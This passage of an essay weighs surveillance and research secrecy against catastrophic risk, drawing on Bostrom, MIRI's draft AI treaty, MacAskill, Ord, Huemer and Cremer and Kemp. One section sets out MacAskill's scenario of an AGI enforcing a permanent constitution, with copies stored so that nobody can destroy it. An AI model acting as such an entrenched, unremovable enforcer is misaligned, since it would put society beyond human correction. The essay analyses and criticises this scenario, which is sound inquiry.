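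Judge Robert Warren barred publication in March 1979. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the magazine to publish could lead to nuclear annihilation, which would make the right to publish meaningless. He also saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Morland thought the secrecy was part of the policy. In a passage Bostrom quotes, he wrote that letting a few experts declare subjects off-limits helped the nuclear establishment "conduct business as usual". The lawsuit gave him some support. Much of the evidence was secret, so the magazine could not answer it publicly. That May, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case.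 Morland's article appeared in November.

No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and the plutonium or enriched uranium for one remained hard to get, so controls on materials still worked after publication. They would work much less well for a pathogen that someone could make from common supplies, so the argument for keeping its recipe secret would be much stronger. Officials would still need a rule that let critics discuss a laboratory's purpose, accidents and budget without publishing its methods.

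### A draft treaty that restricts research

Some people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, want to restrict knowledge as well as equipment. In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. This draft would control the chips that developers use to train advanced AI. Advanced chips resemble uranium in some ways, since few companies can make them and running many of them takes a lot of electricity. But better algorithms could let developers do more with fewer chips, so the draft would also restrict research on frontier AI.

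The drafters want these restrictions to be "as narrow as possible", leaving people free to build safe AI for particular tasks. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Monitoring them would be much less intrusive than putting a tag on 8 billion people.

It is hard to say exactly what research to forbid. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with the agreement, but takes no position on which research it should forbid. The paper suggests that a ban might also cover methods for training AI on scattered computers, because these would make violations harder to detect. That reasoning could extend a ban to many harmless subjects. In the 1970s and 1980s, American agencies tried to block the publication and use of strong encryption, which now protects dissidents as well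 as criminals.

AI researchers do much of their work by writing and talking, so a research ban is partly a ban on speech. To stay narrow, it would have to protect people who argue that the ban is a mistake, that the danger is exaggerated or that inspectors are abusing their powers. Even then, a researcher who believes a forbidden technique is harmless may be unable to prove it without using it. Catholic astronomers had a similar problem after Galileo's trial.

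### Requiring several parties to agree

Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" to make abuse less likely. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information she needed.

Cryptographers have designed small systems of this kind. In 2010 FBI agents hunting two bank robbers collected the numbers of about 150,000 phones that had been near the banks, then looked for numbers that appeared at more than one robbery. Four years later the computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum described a way to do this with encrypted lists. Several agencies would have to cooperate, and they would learn only the numbers that the lists had in common. This would protect the privacy of nearly everyone who had merely been near a bank. But police could use the same search to find everyone who had attended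 three protest marches, so people would still have to decide which searches to allow.

Suppose five keyholders each hold part of a digital key, and four must agree before anyone can search the recordings. If each would wrongly approve one abusive request in five, and they judged independently, fewer than 1 per cent of abusive requests would succeed. If all five shared the same prejudices, one in five would succeed, the same as if one keyholder had decided alone. Geneva, for example, consulted four other churches about Servetus, and all four condemned his theology. This arrangement would protect dissenters best if the keyholders disagreed about morality, as rival states or opposing political parties often do.

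Requiring consent would also block some justified searches. If each party wrongly refused one in ten justified requests, the group would block about 8 per cent of them. Bostrom wants a system that stops attacks with extremely high reliability, so officials would probably demand the power to override refusals. If they got that power, they could use it against dissenters too.

### Time limits and the right to repeal

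Emergency powers can outlast the emergency, as Britain's power to ban terrorist groups did, and a time limit could prevent this. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of research on existential risk, describes a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a disaster by reasserting their authority. It cites a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the severity of the disaster. But governments may use more of these powers when they are already coping badly, so the study does not prove that the powers caused the additional deaths.

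An expiry date, like the one that helped to end the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, protects dissenters better than a right of repeal, which requires opponents of the monitoring to win a vote. In Bostrom's system, they would have to campaign while the government recorded their meetings. Neither expiry nor repeal would remove the cameras, so a later government could switch them on again.

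Time limits also work best for emergencies that end. Bostrom points out that if nobody finds a defence against an easily made weapon, the world will stay vulnerable permanently. Legislators would then face the same danger at every renewal, and few would want to be responsible for letting the monitoring lapse.

The draft AI agreement would end when certain conditions are met, not on a fixed date. The drafters suggest that these might include years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and an established consensus that its methods work. Other possible conditions are strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored AI project. These conditions make sense if the danger is real and someone eventually solves it. If the danger was exaggerated, critics would need another way to get the restrictions lifted.

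### How AI could make rules permanent

Laws often change because the people who enforce them die, change their minds or lose power. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, might prevent this. He draws on earlier work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose a dominant world power wanted to preserve a constitution forever:

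1. It would build an AGI whose goal was to enforce the constitution.
2. It would put this AGI in charge of the country, or make every police and military robot obey the constitution and stop people from building disloyal ones.
3. It would store copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody could easily destroy it.
4. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original AGI to check that they still had the same goals.

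MacAskill compares the reloading to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a permanent treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AI well enough to trust it.

Legislators have tried to make a moral error permanent to prevent a catastrophe. In March 1861 the US Congress, hoping to avert civil war, approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. The war began the following month, and only a few states ratified the proposal. If enough states had ratified it and an AGI had enforced it, neither later voters nor an army could have overturned it.

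MacAskill also thinks lock-in could happen without surveillance. Rulers who lived indefinitely would not have to hand power to a younger generation. People might also choose the values of the AI beings they create, and eventually of their own children. A dictator would not need to watch citizens he had designed to agree with him, so refusing to build Bostrom's Panopticon would not rule out lock-in. He could also design enough such citizens to form the supermajority that is supposed to limit him.

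The same technology could protect dissent. An AGI might enforce permanent guarantees of free speech, fair elections and a workable procedure for amending all other rules more faithfully than frightened officials would. But whoever wrote those guarantees would have to get them right the first time. All this depends on someone being able to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend. Otherwise, it might permanently enforce rules that nobody had chosen.

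### Extinction would end moral progress too

People who want stronger protection against catastrophe have a powerful reply to these worries, which is that extinction would stop moral progress more completely than any police force could. Dissenters have outlasted inquisitions and dictatorships, but nobody would be left after extinction to correct a mistake. Even a century's delay in recognising an injustice, though terrible for its victims, would leave later generations able to put it right.

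The philosopher Toby Ord develops this idea in *The Precipice* (2020). He wants humanity to reach existential security and then undertake a "Long Reflection", a patient, collective discussion of what kind of future is worth having. MacAskill has also argued for keeping many options open so that moral views can continue to improve. Both value security partly because it gives people time to discover their errors. Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a surveillance state that made today's errors permanent would fail by his standard.

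This reply refutes the view that survival never justifies a risk to dissent. It does not show that universal monitoring is worth its risks, because monitoring might replace one permanent loss with another. Suppose that without monitoring there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an open future, in which people can still correct their moral errors. Monitoring cuts the chance of extinction to 5 per cent but creates an 8 per cent chance of permanent lock-in, leaving 87 per cent for an open future. If an open future is worth 100 and extinction zero, monitoring raises the expected value from 90 to 91 when a locked-in future is worth 50, but lowers it to 89 when a locked-in future is worth only 25.

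The decision therefore depends partly on how good present values are. Someone who thinks those values are nearly right will accept a greater risk of lock-in than someone who suspects they contain an error as serious as slavery. Officials chosen to enforce present values are likely to hold the first view.

MacAskill also doubts that extinction would be so final. He guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he puts the chance of aliens settling this part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent. These possibilities might make preventing human extinction about 75 per cent less valuable for the long-term future than it seems, though still very valuable. Nobody can test these guesses, and they don't reduce the loss to the people who would die.

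### Alternatives to watching everyone

In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) reluctantly makes a case for monitoring that he considers the hardest for libertarians like himself to answer. He argues that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper, and that people can use almost any of it to do harm. Eventually one person might be able to kill everyone, and among 8 billion people, somebody would want to. He thinks 100 trillion people could live in the future, so even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives.

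Huemer considers restricting particular technologies, but fears that nobody can list every threat in advance. He doubts that defences would be enough, because destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. That leaves him with constant monitoring of everyone, especially government officials, though he asks readers to suggest a better alternative. Despite his title, he says there is no interesting argument for banning criticism of the government. His version of monitoring is therefore neutral in aim, but the government would still be constantly watching its critics as they spoke.

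Defenders of Enlightenment values, such as political liberty and technological progress, might propose faster invention as protection against catastrophe. Cheap vaccines and better protective masks could blunt an engineered pathogen, and a free society might develop them sooner. These defenders can add that governments have carried out many of the worst massacres in history, and that a world government would want the most dangerous weapons for itself. Their point about governments is well supported, but vaccines and masks would have to arrive in time. Scientists published the genome of the covid-19 virus in January 2020, and countries began vaccinating the public with fully tested vaccines that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but the virus had killed at least 1.8 million people by the end of the year, and a deadlier pathogen might leave less time to develop a vaccine.

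In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković suggests mapping possible technologies so that governments can see in advance which lines of research are dangerous. Such a map could let them leave other research alone, though it would also help anyone looking for a weapon.

Ćirković also warns that expanded surveillance might radicalise people and so create more would-be destroyers. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The example is fictional, but South Africa's ban on the ANC did help turn lawful opponents towards violence. The effect matters less the better the surveillance works. Surveillance that stopped half of all plotters would do no good if it also doubled their number, but if it stopped 99 per cent, it would have to multiply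 their number by 100 to cancel out the benefit.

### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp think Ord's plan puts its steps in the wrong order. People need some idea of which futures are good before they can say what threatens those futures, but Ord leaves that discussion until after humanity is secure. In the meantime, officials would have to decide what counted as a dystopia. Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but they expect much more disagreement about which other futures to prevent.

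The definition of catastrophe could determine whether peaceful dissenters count as a threat. Bostrom's earlier work defined existential risk to include a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest possible level of productivity and control over nature. Under that definition, a movement that peacefully persuaded people to give up advanced technology permanently would cause an existential catastrophe. His vulnerable world hypothesis uses a safer standard, based on mass death and economic collapse. A monitoring agency limited to preventing mass death would have much less reason to investigate such a movement.

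Cremer and Kemp also observe that the organisations most likely to create dangerous technologies, such as armies, large technology companies and powerful states, often control the surveillance too. Huemer's demand that officials be watched as well would help only if someone outside those organisations could see the recordings and act on them.

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks to take and which policies to accept. Such assemblies would make it harder for a small group of experts or officials to impose its fears on everyone else, but their value would depend on who could take part. In 1835 an assembly of South Carolina's voters would almost certainly have approved of burning the abolitionists' mail, whereas one chosen by lot from all the state's residents would probably have had an enslaved majority.
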